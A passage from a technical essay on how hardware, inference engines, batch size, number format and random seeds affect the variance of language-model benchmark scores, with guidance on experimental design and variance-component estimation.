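Agreement was worse for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Moving the model from the H200 to an A100 raised the 99th percentile of the margin to 0.61, and running the model with the transformers library raised it to 2.26. By comparison with the 2.26, the researchers got 0.52 when they deliberately stored the model's attention data in a coarser 8-bit format. They left the transformers runs out of their default baseline for this model, and note that users must decide whether to accept such a difference as noise.

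Using the same seed also doesn't make answers comparable across engines that draw tokens differently. Some software picks a single random number between 0 and 1 and finds the token whose slice of the cumulative probability contains it. Karvonen and colleagues had to reproduce vLLM's sampling procedure in transformers to compare the two. When engines sample differently, an evaluator can't infer from different answers under the same seed that their arithmetic differs.

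### Shifts in the expected score

Sampling more answers averages out the effect of broken seed matching, but not a shift in the expected score. Pape and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such shifts can persist when answers are sampled. They repeated their GSM8K comparison of inference engines at temperature 0.7, with two models and 12 seeds, and report nearly the same gap between the best and worst engines as under greedy decoding. DeepSeek R1 Distill scored 61.70% with Ollama, compared with 61.87% in the greedy runs.

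Correcting Ollama's start token and repetition penalty showed that most of that gap comes from setup errors. The experiment demonstrates that random sampling does not hide a change to the model's token probabilities, but it is not evidence that rounding alone changes those probabilities enough to matter.

The scores from Yuan and colleagues allow a weak test of rounding by itself, and they don't suggest that lower precision generally makes a model worse. Across the six configurations, R1-Llama averaged 84.8% on MATH500 in BF16 and 83.8% in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 answers per question, it scored higher in FP32 (43.9%) than in BF16 (42.7%). R1-Qwen's scores in the two formats differed by less than 0.1 points on MATH500 and by 0.4 points on AIME'24.

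Shared seeds can also make the MATH500 gap for R1-Llama look more certain than it is. Dividing each format's standard deviation by √6 gives the 1-point gap a standard error of 0.16 points, but this assumes that the six runs are independent. If the FP32 runs largely repeat one another's answers, they provide little more information than a single run, and the standard error is about 0.4 points or more.

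R1-Llama also has the largest gap between GPU counts. In FP16, its AIME'24 score with 16 answers per question was 44.4% on two GPUs and 41.3% on four. With 64 answers, the scores were 44.0% and 42.5%. Each gap is a little over two standard errors if the answers are independent. But this is the most striking of about three dozen such comparisons, and the model's FP32 scores with 64 answers are slightly higher on four GPUs than on two. This setting would be a sensible place for a larger experiment to look for a common shift.

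Such an experiment would need far more answers. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two configurations at the usual 5% significance level, using independent draws on the same questions. With an answer-sampling variance of 0.10, the required number of answers per configuration is

$$NK = \frac{2 \times 0.10 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.005^2} \approx 63{,}000.$$

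That is about 2,100 answers to each AIME'24 question or 125 to each MATH500 question. Yuan and colleagues collected at most 2,000 answers per configuration, so the difference between two configurations has a standard error of about 1 point.

MATH500 is the better choice even though the total number of answers is the same, because sampling more answers per question does not reduce the question-specific shifts. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points, they alone give the difference between two configurations a standard error of 0.5 points on 30 questions, but only 0.13 on 500. With AIME'24, the evaluator could establish a half-point difference on those 30 problems and still not know whether it holds for similar problems.

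Experiments of this size are feasible on open-weight models. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) sampled gpt-oss-20b 1,500 times on each of the 500 MATH-500 problems at each of 16 temperatures. That gave 750,000 answers per temperature, about twelve times as many as the half-point test needs from one configuration. Sampling for all four models in the paper took about 14,000 GPU-hours.

Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a closed frontier model. Karvonen and colleagues' method requires access to the weights, and an outside evaluator can't choose the GPU type or batch size behind a commercial service. Pape and colleagues warn that managed services may change the engine, the hardware or the model revision without telling users. An evaluator could detect a half-point shift in such a service's expected score by comparing two large sets of answers, but the cause might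 be a model update rather than the arithmetic. The provider could run the controlled comparison.

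## Planning the repeated runs

Before the first run, an evaluator has to decide which parts of the setup will change between runs. Repeated runs reveal the effect of a factor only if that factor changes. If two factors always change together, no later analysis can separate their effects.

### Fixing, varying or removing each factor

Fixing a factor means using one level in every run and naming that level beside the score. Varying it means using several levels across the runs. Removing its effect means changing the computation or the comparison so that the factor no longer influences the result.

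| Factor | Fix it | Vary it | Remove its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | To report accuracy on this exact test | To generalize to similar questions | From differences only, by using the same questions in both runs |
| Prompt wording | If the result names the prompt | If any equivalent wording would do | From differences, but only in part, because models react differently to wording |
| Seed | To replay a run | To estimate the expected score | Greedy decoding, which also changes what the score measures |
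| GPU type | If the score is for named hardware | If readers will use other hardware | FP32 arithmetic removes most of it |
| GPU count | As for GPU type, recording how the GPUs divide the model | As for GPU type | Whole layers on each GPU, or the same order of addition for any count |
| Batch size | Only with special scheduling | To reflect normal load | Batch-invariant kernels |
| Engine | In most evaluations | To report a separate score for each engine | Not possible |

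Batch size is hard to hold constant because the setting in an engine is usually a maximum. As *CoRun* explains, modern servers admit new requests and drop finished ones between tokens, so the actual batch grows and shrinks throughout a run. If an evaluator sends 500 questions with a maximum of 32, the longest answers finish in a nearly empty batch. Sending one request at a time keeps the batch size constant, but it is slow. Varying the batch size is much easier, since shuffling the questions changes which ones are batched together without extra compute.

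### Crossed and nested designs

Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve greedy configurations in a crossed design of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. This design lets each run serve several comparisons. The same twelve runs can be used to compare six A100 scores with six L40S scores, and six two-GPU scores with six four-GPU scores.

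Splitting repeated runs into small subsets leaves few runs in each. For R1-Qwen on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation across batch sizes was 3.33 points on two L40S cards and 13.47 points on four. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the difference is weak evidence that GPU count matters. If the true spreads were equal, the standard deviations from two sets of three runs would still differ by at least this ratio about one time in nine.

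A factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. Engine versions are nested in engines, and individual machines are nested in GPU types. An evaluator with one A100 server and one L40S server can't tell whether a difference comes from the GPU type or from something else about those two servers, such as the driver. Separating the effect of GPU type from that of the individual server requires at least two servers of each type. Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison of five computing clusters has the same problem because the clusters differed in several ways.

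Questions can be crossed with configurations, so that every configuration answers the same ones, or nested in them, so that each configuration gets its own. Take the invented components from the earlier example, with a question variance of 0.118, a common shift of 0.00004, a question-specific shift of 0.002 and a residual of 0.090. If two configurations each answer the same 200 questions once, the difference between their scores has a chance error of 3.0 points. If each configuration gets its own 200 questions, the error is 4.6 points, because one set may be harder than the other. The average of the two scores is more precise with separate questions, with a standard error of 2.3 points for 400 different questions and 2.9 points for 200 shared ones. An evaluator should therefore use the same questions on each configuration to find out whether hardware matters, and different questions to get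 the most precise overall score.

The worst design changes two factors together. Suppose a model scores 70% on an A100 at temperature 0.2 and 66% on an L40S at temperature 0.8. The table lists three explanations for the difference and the scores each predicts for the two untested combinations if chance error is ignored.

| Explanation | A100 at 0.2 (run) | L40S at 0.8 (run) | A100 at 0.8 (not run) | L40S at 0.2 (not run) |
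|---|---|---|---|---|
| The L40S costs 4 points | 70 | 66 | 70 | 66 |
| The higher temperature costs 4 points | 70 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| The L40S costs 1 point and the higher temperature 3 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 69 |

All three explanations fit the data, as does any other pair of effects that adds up to a loss of 4 points. Statisticians call such effects confounded. Repeating the same two runs a hundred times would measure the scores of 70 and 66 more precisely but wouldn't help choose between the explanations. Either of the missing runs would separate the two effects if temperature has the same effect on both GPUs, and running both would also test that assumption.

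### What CoEvalChain shows about hardware

Variation from other sources is easily attributed to hardware, as in the paper by Yang and colleagues proposing the evaluation framework CoEvalChain. Their abstract cites hardware-induced variance as a problem and reports that ten runs of one model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had a standard deviation of 1.67 points. The standard deviation across the leaderboard's ten best models was only 0.91 points.

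However, all ten runs used a single computing node, with minor changes to the inference parameters, so the 1.67 points do not measure differences between GPU types. The figure includes answer sampling and the effects of the changed parameters, and may include numeric noise from changing batches. It is an average over several models and amounts to fewer than three problems. Sampling could account for all of it. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, averaged 83.6% with a standard deviation of 1.92 points, and sampling could produce up to 2.9 points if the marks on different problems were independent.

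The comparison with the leaderboard also needs care, because ten equally good models whose scores each had independent noise of 1.67 points would typically show a standard deviation of about 1.67 points, not 0.91. The leaders' scores are probably less noisy, since a model that solves nearly every problem has few results that are likely to change between runs. Picking the top ten from a longer list also narrows their spread. On LiveCodeBench, scores varied more among the leaders (3.08 points) than across repeated runs (1.68).

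The second experiment, discussed earlier, used three GPU types, but its ten configuration profiles also differed in their decoding parameters. For the five smaller models, the average standard deviation on HumanEval fell from 1.92 to 0.51 points, a factor of 3.7. Each new score averages ten results, which would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2 if the results were independent. Gemini-2.5-Flash's standard deviation on GPQA Diamond also fell by a factor of 3.7, from 2.53 to 0.69 points, although the three GPU types cannot have run that model because Google does not release its weights. Averaging alone could explain most of the improvement.

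Two other features of the design would hide a hardware effect or be mistaken for one. If every round uses the same ten profiles, any shift caused by a GPU type is the same in each round and doesn't add to the spread between rounds. The framework also gives different nodes different subsets of the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.95% on one part of HumanEval and 90.44% on another, so a node could appear 5.5 points better just because of the questions it received.

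To estimate the effect of hardware, the researchers could have run the same questions on all three GPU types with each of four decoding profiles, for twelve runs in total. They could then have compared GPUs within each profile and averaged the differences across profiles.

### Shared or independent random draws

When answers are sampled, the evaluator also has to choose whether to give every configuration the same random draws or each its own. Shared draws isolate numeric effects, but only until the outputs diverge. Independent draws show how much the score varies in ordinary use, where nobody coordinates seeds.

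Let $\rho$ again be the correlation between the residuals of two configurations that answer the same question with the same seed. For $N$ questions, $K$ answers to each and $C$ configurations, answer sampling contributes

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)\sigma_e^2}{NK} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{[1+(C-1)\rho]\,\sigma_e^2}{NCK}$$

to the variance of a difference between two configurations and to the variance of the average over all of them, respectively. With 500 questions, one answer each, a residual variance of 0.09 and $\rho = 0.9$, sharing the draws cuts the chance error of a difference from 1.9 to 0.6 points. But it raises the chance error of an average over four configurations from 0.7 to 1.3 points, because the four runs largely repeat the same answers. Shared draws are therefore the better choice for detecting a hardware effect, and independent draws for estimating the score.

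A correlation of 0.9 is plausible only for short answers. Reasoning models' outputs diverge early relative to their length, so sharing seeds helps little. For these models, an evaluator can feed one configuration's text to the others and compare their next-token probabilities, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This measures numeric noise along the whole answer, but not its effect on the score.

Sharing random numbers works only if the engine ties them to the request. The LMSYS post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes that PyTorch's standard sampling function can return different tokens when the batch changes. The SGLang engine's deterministic mode instead generates the random numbers from a seeded hash function, so the same input and seed always give the same token. *CoRun* likewise attaches the random number generator's state to the request,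 because a request may move within the batch.

SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* lists 42 as the default sampling seed. An evaluator who requests eight answers to a question in deterministic mode without setting seeds will therefore get the same answer eight times. To avoid this, the evaluator can build each seed from the question number and the answer number, so that the third answer to question 17 has seed 17003 on every configuration. If the draws should be independent across configurations, the evaluator can append the configuration number to the seed.

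### Dividing a fixed budget

The variance formula divides each component by the number of separate values the evaluator averages. Evaluators can also use it to choose how to collect a fixed number of answers. The table applies it to six ways of collecting 1,600 answers, using the same invented components and independent draws. The first standard error is for claims about similar questions, and the second is for claims about only the questions in the test.

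| Plan | Standard error, similar questions | Standard error, these questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 configuration, 8 answers per cell | 2.64 points | 1.03 points |
| 200 questions, 4 configurations, 2 answers per cell | 2.57 points | 0.83 points |
| 200 questions, 8 configurations, 1 answer per cell | 2.55 points | 0.79 points |
| 400 questions, 4 configurations, 1 answer per cell | 1.90 points | 0.82 points |
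| 1,600 questions, 1 configuration, 1 answer each | 1.31 points | 0.99 points |
| 1,600 questions divided at random among 4 configurations, 1 answer each | 1.19 points | 0.82 points |

If a claim extends to similar questions beyond those tested, adding questions improves precision far more than anything else. Once the evaluator has as many questions as possible, dividing them among several hardware and kernel configurations improves precision further without requiring more answers. If the claim covers only a fixed set of, say, 200 questions, repeated answers help most when they come from different configurations. Going from one configuration to four gives most of the possible gain.

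This example assumes a common shift of 0.63 points, but no experiment has yet established one of that size. If the true shift is zero, the six standard errors in the last column all lie between 0.76 and 0.81 points. Spreading answers over configurations protects the score in case there is a shift that the evaluator hasn't measured, and the only extra work is setting up more machines.

That work can enter the calculation too. Suppose that renting and checking another configuration costs as much as generating $S$ answers. For a fixed set of questions, the most economical number of answers per configuration is

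$$m = \sqrt{\frac{S\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_h^2/N}}.$$

With $S = 200$ and the components above, $m$ is 600, or three answers to each of the 200 questions before moving to the next configuration. If there were no common shift, $m$ would be about 1,340, or nearly seven answers per question.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to tell two models apart. For a standard deviation of 1.67 points and a true difference of 0.91, the result is 26 runs per model. With that many runs, the chance of finding a significant difference is only about half, and raising it to 80% would take about 53 runs per model. Both run counts are valid only if every run uses a newly drawn configuration.

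### Models behind an API

When a model is available only through an API, the provider usually hides the hardware, batch size and engine version, but the evaluator can still choose when to send the requests. Because batch size depends on the server's load, runs at different times are likely to use different batch sizes, and possibly different hardware.

An evaluator who wants eight answers per question can reasonably run the full question set once on each of eight occasions, covering busy and quiet hours, weekdays and a weekend. On each occasion the evaluator shuffles the questions and records the time and any version identifier that the service returns. To compare two models, the evaluator alternates between them question by question, so that both run under the same conditions. It also helps to start each occasion with the same few prompts, using greedy decoding, and save the outputs.

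The occasion then replaces the configuration in the variance formula, but batch size, hardware, cached text, engine updates and new model weights can all cause shifts between occasions. A change that appears one day and persists suggests an update. A difference that returns every evening suggests load, although a provider might also send evening traffic to different hardware. Neither pattern shows that rounding caused the difference.

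A small shift will rarely be detectable from the scores alone. With 200 questions and the components above, scores from different occasions would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points without a common shift and 2.2 points with a common shift of 0.63 points. Spreading the passes across days is still worthwhile because it keeps one unusual day from determining the result.

### Batch-invariant modes and LayerCast

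Evaluators can remove some of the noise when they run models on their own machines. Both vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant kernels through a single setting. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which it has worked, from small Qwen and Llama models to DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. It warns that the mode may reduce speed but gives no figure, though several groups have published measurements.

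| Source | Workload | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on vLLM, 1,000 short answers | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before the lab improved the attention kernel) |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on SGLang, 256 requests | 24% to 55% more time |
| *CoRun* | One token for each of 32 requests | 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
| *LLM-42* | One deterministic request joins an ordinary batch | 56% lower throughput for the whole batch |

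The workloads differ too much to rank the engines. A commercial provider might be reluctant to offer the mode to individual customers because one request that uses it slows down everyone else in the batch (last row). *LLM-42* proposes a system that imposes determinism only on the requests that need it.

*CoRun* reduces latency in another way. Most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch shape stays the same. The system therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a constant size with dummy requests while it generates tokens. This lets it keep most of the faster kernels. The 88.4 milliseconds fall to 32.6, and throughput is 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

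These modes work better for some models than for others. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one H200 GPU, comparing all the logits for the next token bit by bit. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the engine read the prompt, and the use of cached text. They also compared logits from generating a text with logits from reading the same text as a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B with the FlashAttention 3 kernel, the logits in that mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of 90 between piece sizes. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma 3 4B. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but not Gemma 3 4B.

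Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and that different logits often lead to the same token. Still, an evaluator should test deterministic mode on the model being evaluated before relying on it. SGLang includes a test that sends one prompt 50 times in batches of varying size and counts the different outputs. When LMSYS ran it with Qwen3-8B, normal mode produced three or four outputs, depending on the attention kernel, and deterministic mode produced one. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, selects its kernels before serving begins and never changes them with the load. They support this design with a formal proof, and the engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

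Batch-invariant kernels are meant to rule out flips entirely, but even a perfect batch-invariant mode applies to only one setup at a time. *CoRun*'s guarantee excludes changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and tensor-parallel setup. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, reduces the differences between setups. It stores the weights in BF16, converts each one to FP32 just before use, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. Yuan and colleagues report that full FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16, and that LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of R1-Qwen's greedy answers to MATH500 diverged across batch sizes and GPU setups, compared with nearly all of them in BF16.

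When answers are sampled, removing numeric noise can take more computing time than it is worth. It increased running time by 34% on average for the two faster attention kernels that LMSYS tested, which leaves about a quarter fewer answers for the same computing time. In the example with 200 fixed questions and eight answers each, that raises the answer-sampling error from 0.75 to 0.87 points.

### The case for a repeatable run

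Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should not accept nondeterminism just because the system is already random. Engineers who tolerate small unexplained differences may overlook real bugs among them. If a run is exactly repeatable, a second laboratory with the same hardware and software can check every token, and any mismatch points to an error in the setup. Debugging is also easier, because if an evaluator edits a prompt and the answer changes, the edit must be the cause.

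A deterministic engine does not make the score itself more accurate. R1-Qwen solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME'24 problems on six equally valid A100 configurations. A deterministic engine on one of them would produce the same number every time, whether that number was 11 or 16. Under the definition of determinism that Qin and colleagues use, a system can be deterministic and still compute different logits from those the model's designers intended.

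FP32 partly answers this objection, because greedy scores in that format hardly differ between setups and are closer to what exact arithmetic would give. But a greedy answer still depends on near-ties that a tiny change to the prompt could reverse, and most people run these models in 16-bit formats. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling for evaluators with enough computing power, and FP32 for those who can do only a single greedy run.

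For an error bar, the objection to determinism outweighs the case for it, but evaluators can have the benefits of both. In a deterministic mode with per-request seeds, eight answers generated from eight recorded seeds are independent of one another, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce them exactly. All eight still come from one configuration, so measuring how much that configuration shifts the results requires a second one.

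## Estimating each variance component

An evaluator can estimate all four variance components from the scores of several configurations, each run several times on the same questions. The arithmetic is short, but the estimate of the common shift is usually poor because its precision depends mainly on the number of configurations, not the number of answers.

### From mean squares to components

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 questions on 4 configurations and collects 8 answers in each cell, with independent random draws throughout. That makes 6,400 answers in a crossed design, the layout that suits comparisons between configurations. Analysis of variance condenses these marks into four mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary independently. For $N$ questions, $C$ configurations and $K$ answers per cell,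 they are

$$MS_q = \frac{CK}{N-1}\sum_i(\bar s_i-\bar s)^2, \qquad MS_g = \frac{NK}{C-1}\sum_c(\bar s_c-\bar s)^2,$$

$$MS_h = \frac{K}{(N-1)(C-1)}\sum_{i,c}(\bar s_{ic}-\bar s_i-\bar s_c+\bar s)^2, \qquad MS_e = \frac{1}{NC(K-1)}\sum_{i,c,k}(s_{ick}-\bar s_{ic})^2.$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the average for a question, $\bar s_c$ for a configuration and $\bar s_{ic}$ for a cell. With the invented components from earlier (0.118 for questions, 0.00004 for the common shift, 0.002 for question-specific shifts and 0.090 for the residual), the mean squares have these expected values.

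| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value | With the invented components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 199 | $\sigma_e^2 + K\sigma_h^2 + CK\sigma_q^2$ | 3.882 |
| Configuration | 3 | $\sigma_e^2 + K\sigma_h^2 + NK\sigma_g^2$ | 0.170 |
| Question by configuration | 597 | $\sigma_e^2 + K\sigma_h^2$ | 0.106 |
| Residual | 5,600 | $\sigma_e^2$ | 0.090 |

The configuration row shows how these formulas are derived. All configurations answer the same questions, so question difficulty cannot make their averages differ. The differences come from the common shift, the average of 200 question-specific shifts and the average of 1,600 residuals. Their combined variance is $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_h^2/200 + \sigma_e^2/1600$. Multiplying this by 1,600, the number of answers in each average, gives the expected value in the table.

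Each row contains everything in a lower row plus one new component, so subtraction recovers the components:

$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = 0.090, \qquad \hat\sigma_h^2 = \frac{0.106-0.090}{8} = 0.002,$$

$$\hat\sigma_g^2 = \frac{0.170-0.106}{1600} = 0.00004, \qquad \hat\sigma_q^2 = \frac{3.882-0.106}{32} = 0.118.$$

The square root of 0.00004 is 0.63 percentage points, the common shift that went into the example.

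### Why four configurations say so little

In a real experiment, the mean squares vary around their expected values, and the configuration mean square varies widely because it has only 3 degrees of freedom. Even if every mean square equaled its expected value, the evaluator could not show that a common shift exists. The usual test divides the configuration mean square by the question-by-configuration mean square, which gives F = 0.170/0.106 = 1.60. With 3 and 597 degrees of freedom, F must exceed about 2.6 to be significant at the 5% level. If there were no common shift, a value of 1.60 or more would occur about 19% of the time.

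An approximate upper limit for the shift comes from the chi-squared distribution, assuming that common shifts follow a normal distribution. The 2.5% point for 3 degrees of freedom is 0.216, so

$$\sigma_g \le \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.170/0.216 - 0.106}{1600}} \approx 0.038.$$

The data are therefore compatible with any standard deviation from zero to 3.8 points, although the true value is 0.63. From this range, the evaluator cannot tell whether hardware noise is negligible or the largest source of error on a 200-question test.

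The table shows the effect of adding configurations, still with 200 questions and 8 answers per cell. The upper limits again assume that the mean squares equal their expected values.

| Configurations | Answers in total | Chance of a significant result | Chance of a negative estimate | Upper limit for the common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,400 | 18% | 40% | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 12,800 | 27% | 26% | 1.9 points |
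| 12 | 19,200 | 34% | 19% | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 32,000 | 47% | 11% | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 80,000 | 77% | 2% | 1.0 point |

With four configurations and the same 200 questions, the chance of a significant result can't exceed about two thirds, however many answers the model gives, because extra answers don't average out the question-specific shifts. Using about 2,250 questions, again with 8 answers per cell, would raise the chance to 80%. A significant result would still show only that a shift exists, not how large shifts typically are. With four configurations, the 95% interval for the shifts' standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, even when each configuration's average is perfectly precise.

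### Negative estimates

Although a variance cannot be negative, its estimate can be, because the estimate is the difference between two noisy numbers. If the configuration mean square were 0.090 instead of 0.170, the estimate would be (0.090 − 0.106)/1600, or −0.00001. With four configurations, the estimate would be negative in about 40% of experiments under the invented components, and in about 61% if there were no common shift.

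A negative estimate means that the configurations differed less than expected from the other sources of noise. It does not show that the common shift is zero. Setting the estimate to zero is reasonable when a formula needs a variance, but the evaluator should still report the upper limit. Anyone averaging estimates from several experiments should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zeros makes the average too high.

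A clearly negative estimate for the question-specific shifts, by contrast, probably means that the configurations reused the same random seeds. Answers within a cell remain independent, so if the residuals again have a correlation of $\rho$ between configurations, the estimate falls by $\rho\sigma_e^2/K$. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the expected estimate from 0.002 to −0.0036.

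### Comparing run averages with single questions

An evaluator can also look for a common shift by comparing two estimates of the variance of a run's score. Wang makes this comparison for repeated answers to a fixed set of questions. The run-average estimate is the variance of the scores from several complete runs. The question-level estimate is the variance between runs on each question, averaged over the questions and divided by the number of questions.

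The run-average and question-level estimates agree on average only if the noise acts independently on each question. If there is a shift common to all questions in a run, the run-average estimate contains all of $\sigma_g^2$, while the question-level estimate contains only $\sigma_g^2/N$. A larger run-average estimate therefore points to a common shift.

In the example with 200 questions and 8 answers per cell, the expected value of the run-average estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.03 points, and that of the question-level estimate to 0.82 points. The difference between their squares is the variance of the common shift, which has a standard deviation of 0.63 points. This comparison is equivalent to the F test and has the same weakness. With four runs, the 1.03 is uncertain by about 40% in either direction, so the gap between 1.03 and 0.82 could easily be chance.

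Wang illustrates the difference in precision with 100 questions and 5 runs, in which every answer has an independent 50% chance of being right, so the true standard deviation of a run's score is 5 points. Over 10,000 simulated experiments, the variance of the run-average estimate was about 500 times that of the question-level estimate. The run-average estimate is typically off by about 70% of the true variance, and the question-level estimate by about 3%.

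The factor of 500 is partly due to the 50% chance of success on each question. It would be 100, the number of questions, if scores were normally distributed, and a little over 30 if every question had a 90% chance of success. The question-level estimate is still much better wherever independence holds, so it suits answer sampling with a separate seed for each answer. It is unsuitable for detecting a common shift because it barely changes when one occurs.

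The standard deviations across configurations that Yuan and colleagues published are run-average estimates, which is one reason they vary so much. With scores for each question, anyone could also compute the question-level estimate.

An evaluator with many configurations can also test every pair for a significant difference. If there is no common shift, about 5% of pairs should differ at the 5% level. Wang applies this check to models that differ only in their training seed. More pairs differed than expected by chance on the nq benchmark, and fewer did on hellaswag. Training seeds can therefore shift scores across a whole benchmark, but the effect depends on the benchmark.

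### Models for right-or-wrong scores

The analysis of variance treats effects as additive and assumes the same residual variance for every question. Right-or-wrong scores violate both assumptions. A question the model gets right half the time has a residual variance of 0.25, and one it gets right 99% of the time has a residual variance of about 0.01. Wang finds that a model's chances of success across questions fit a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average score. For a score of 70%, that distribution has peaks at 0 and 1.

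This matters little for the common shift, since each configuration's average covers hundreds of questions, but it matters more for the question-specific shifts. The standard formulas give the estimate of 0.002 a standard error of about 0.0008. If the chances of success follow a beta distribution with the example's mean and variance, the standard error is closer to 0.0011, and a result that looked clearly significant becomes borderline. One remedy is a permutation test, which shuffles each question's 32 answers among the four configurations many times and checks how often the shuffled data show differences as large as the real ones.

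Another remedy is a mixed-effects logistic model, one of the generalized linear mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend. "Mixed" means that the model combines fixed effects with random ones. It adds the effects on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{p_{ic}}{1-p_{ic}} = \beta + q_i + g_c + h_{ic}.$$

A configuration effect of 0.05 on the log-odds scale raises a 50% chance of success by 1.25 points, a 90% chance by 0.45 points and a 99% chance by 0.05 points. The average of $p(1-p)$ over the questions is the residual variance, and multiplying a small common shift by it converts the shift to score points. In the example, 0.63 points corresponds to 0.07 on the log-odds scale.

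The logistic model is preferable when many questions are nearly always answered correctly or nearly always incorrectly and the evaluator cares about question-specific effects. It can also be fitted when cells are missing, for instance because one server failed halfway through a run. It cannot separate a question-specific shift from a residual in an experiment with greedy decoding and one answer per cell.

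Messing fits a linear mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which estimates variances after allowing for the fixed effects, and refits it on the log-odds scale as a check. In a balanced design, REML gives the same estimates as subtraction unless an estimate would be negative. The software formula for a hardware experiment would contain `(1|question) + (1|configuration) + (1|question:configuration)`, one term for each random effect.

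The check on Messing's MMLU data shows that the scale can matter for small components. Changing the scale hardly affected the share of variance from differences between questions, but the prompt terms' share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Numeric noise is probably a small component too, so an evaluator who reports it as a percentage should name the scale.

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives the size of the common shift its own probability distribution. The estimated size can't be negative, and uncertainty about it carries over into every later calculation. With four configurations, however, the estimate depends heavily on the prior distribution. An evaluator who assumes that shifts rarely exceed 1 point will conclude much the same afterwards, so they should also report the result under a looser assumption.

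The Bayesian approach is most useful when the evaluator has data on several models and tests, because it can pool them. Running one model on one test in four configurations gives 3 degrees of freedom. Doing the same for twenty combinations of model and test gives 60, which raises the chance of detecting the hypothetical common shift from 18% to about 84%. This assumes that the shifts are independent across the twenty combinations and have a similar typical size. A fully Bayesian model can relax the assumption of similar size by letting the typical size vary.

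### What published decompositions varied

Before language models became the main concern, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) measured numeric noise in training separately from other sources of variance, such as the random starting weights and the choice of data. Numeric noise in training differs from numeric noise at inference because rounding during training changes the weights.

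Of four recent decompositions of language model score variance, only *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varies the GPU type while holding the rest of the setup fixed. The other three include numeric noise in another variance term.

| Study | What it varied | Where numeric noise ends up |
|---|---|---|
| *ReasonBENCH* | Question, model or reasoning strategy, repeated run | In the repeat effect and the residual |
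| *Brittlebench* | Question and prompt wording, with one run per prompt | In the prompt component |
| Messing | Question, prompt, temperature, model or judge, replication | In the replication and cell-level terms |
| Fang and colleagues | GPU type, number format, batch size and decoding settings, one at a time | In the factor under study |

*ReasonBENCH* fits its terms in a fixed order, attributing variance to benchmarks, systems and questions before repeated runs. The small shares for repeated runs mentioned earlier are 1.2% when the reasoning strategy varies and 0.6% when the model varies. Another 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively, are unexplained. The paper treats this unexplained share as its central finding, but that share would include noise from ordinary answer sampling, which differs between questions within a run.

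The repeat effect is closer to a common shift, because all the questions in a run share it. Chance alone makes it larger than zero, since each of the six tasks has only 50 to 109 questions. If the published shares are sums of squares, as the fixed order suggests, luck on individual answers would give repeats about 0.3% of the variance even without a common shift. The other half of the 0.6% could still matter, because if the total variance were 0.2, it would correspond to a shift of about 2.4 points between runs. The models ran behind commercial services, so changes on the provider's side could have caused such a shift.

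The same study compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, and the scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. The paper lists batching by the provider and randomness within the strategies as possible causes.

Comparing percentages across papers can be misleading, as the results for prompts show. The prompt component accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU in *Brittlebench*, but only 2.7% in Messing's analysis. *Brittlebench* adds typos, stray characters and similar disturbances to the prompts, while Messing uses four equivalent instructions. The denominators also differ, because *Brittlebench* divides up the variance of single answers, while Messing divides up the variance of an average over 200 questions, four prompts and eight replications. Prompt effects that help on some questions and hurt on others largely cancel in such an average.

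Numeric noise probably accounts for little of the prompt component in *Brittlebench* on multiple-choice tests, because models answer with a single letter and have little room to diverge. Its share could be larger on open-ended tasks.

Messing's estimate of the prompt component is imprecise, as any estimate from only four prompts would be. A fifth prompt mistakenly left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Scoring them as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. On a safety test with three language-model judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and replication for less than 0.5%. Replication variance was large for single items, but averaging so many answers shrinks it quickly. A shift on the provider's side that affected all calls equally would not appear in the replication term.

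### GPU type and number format tested one at a time

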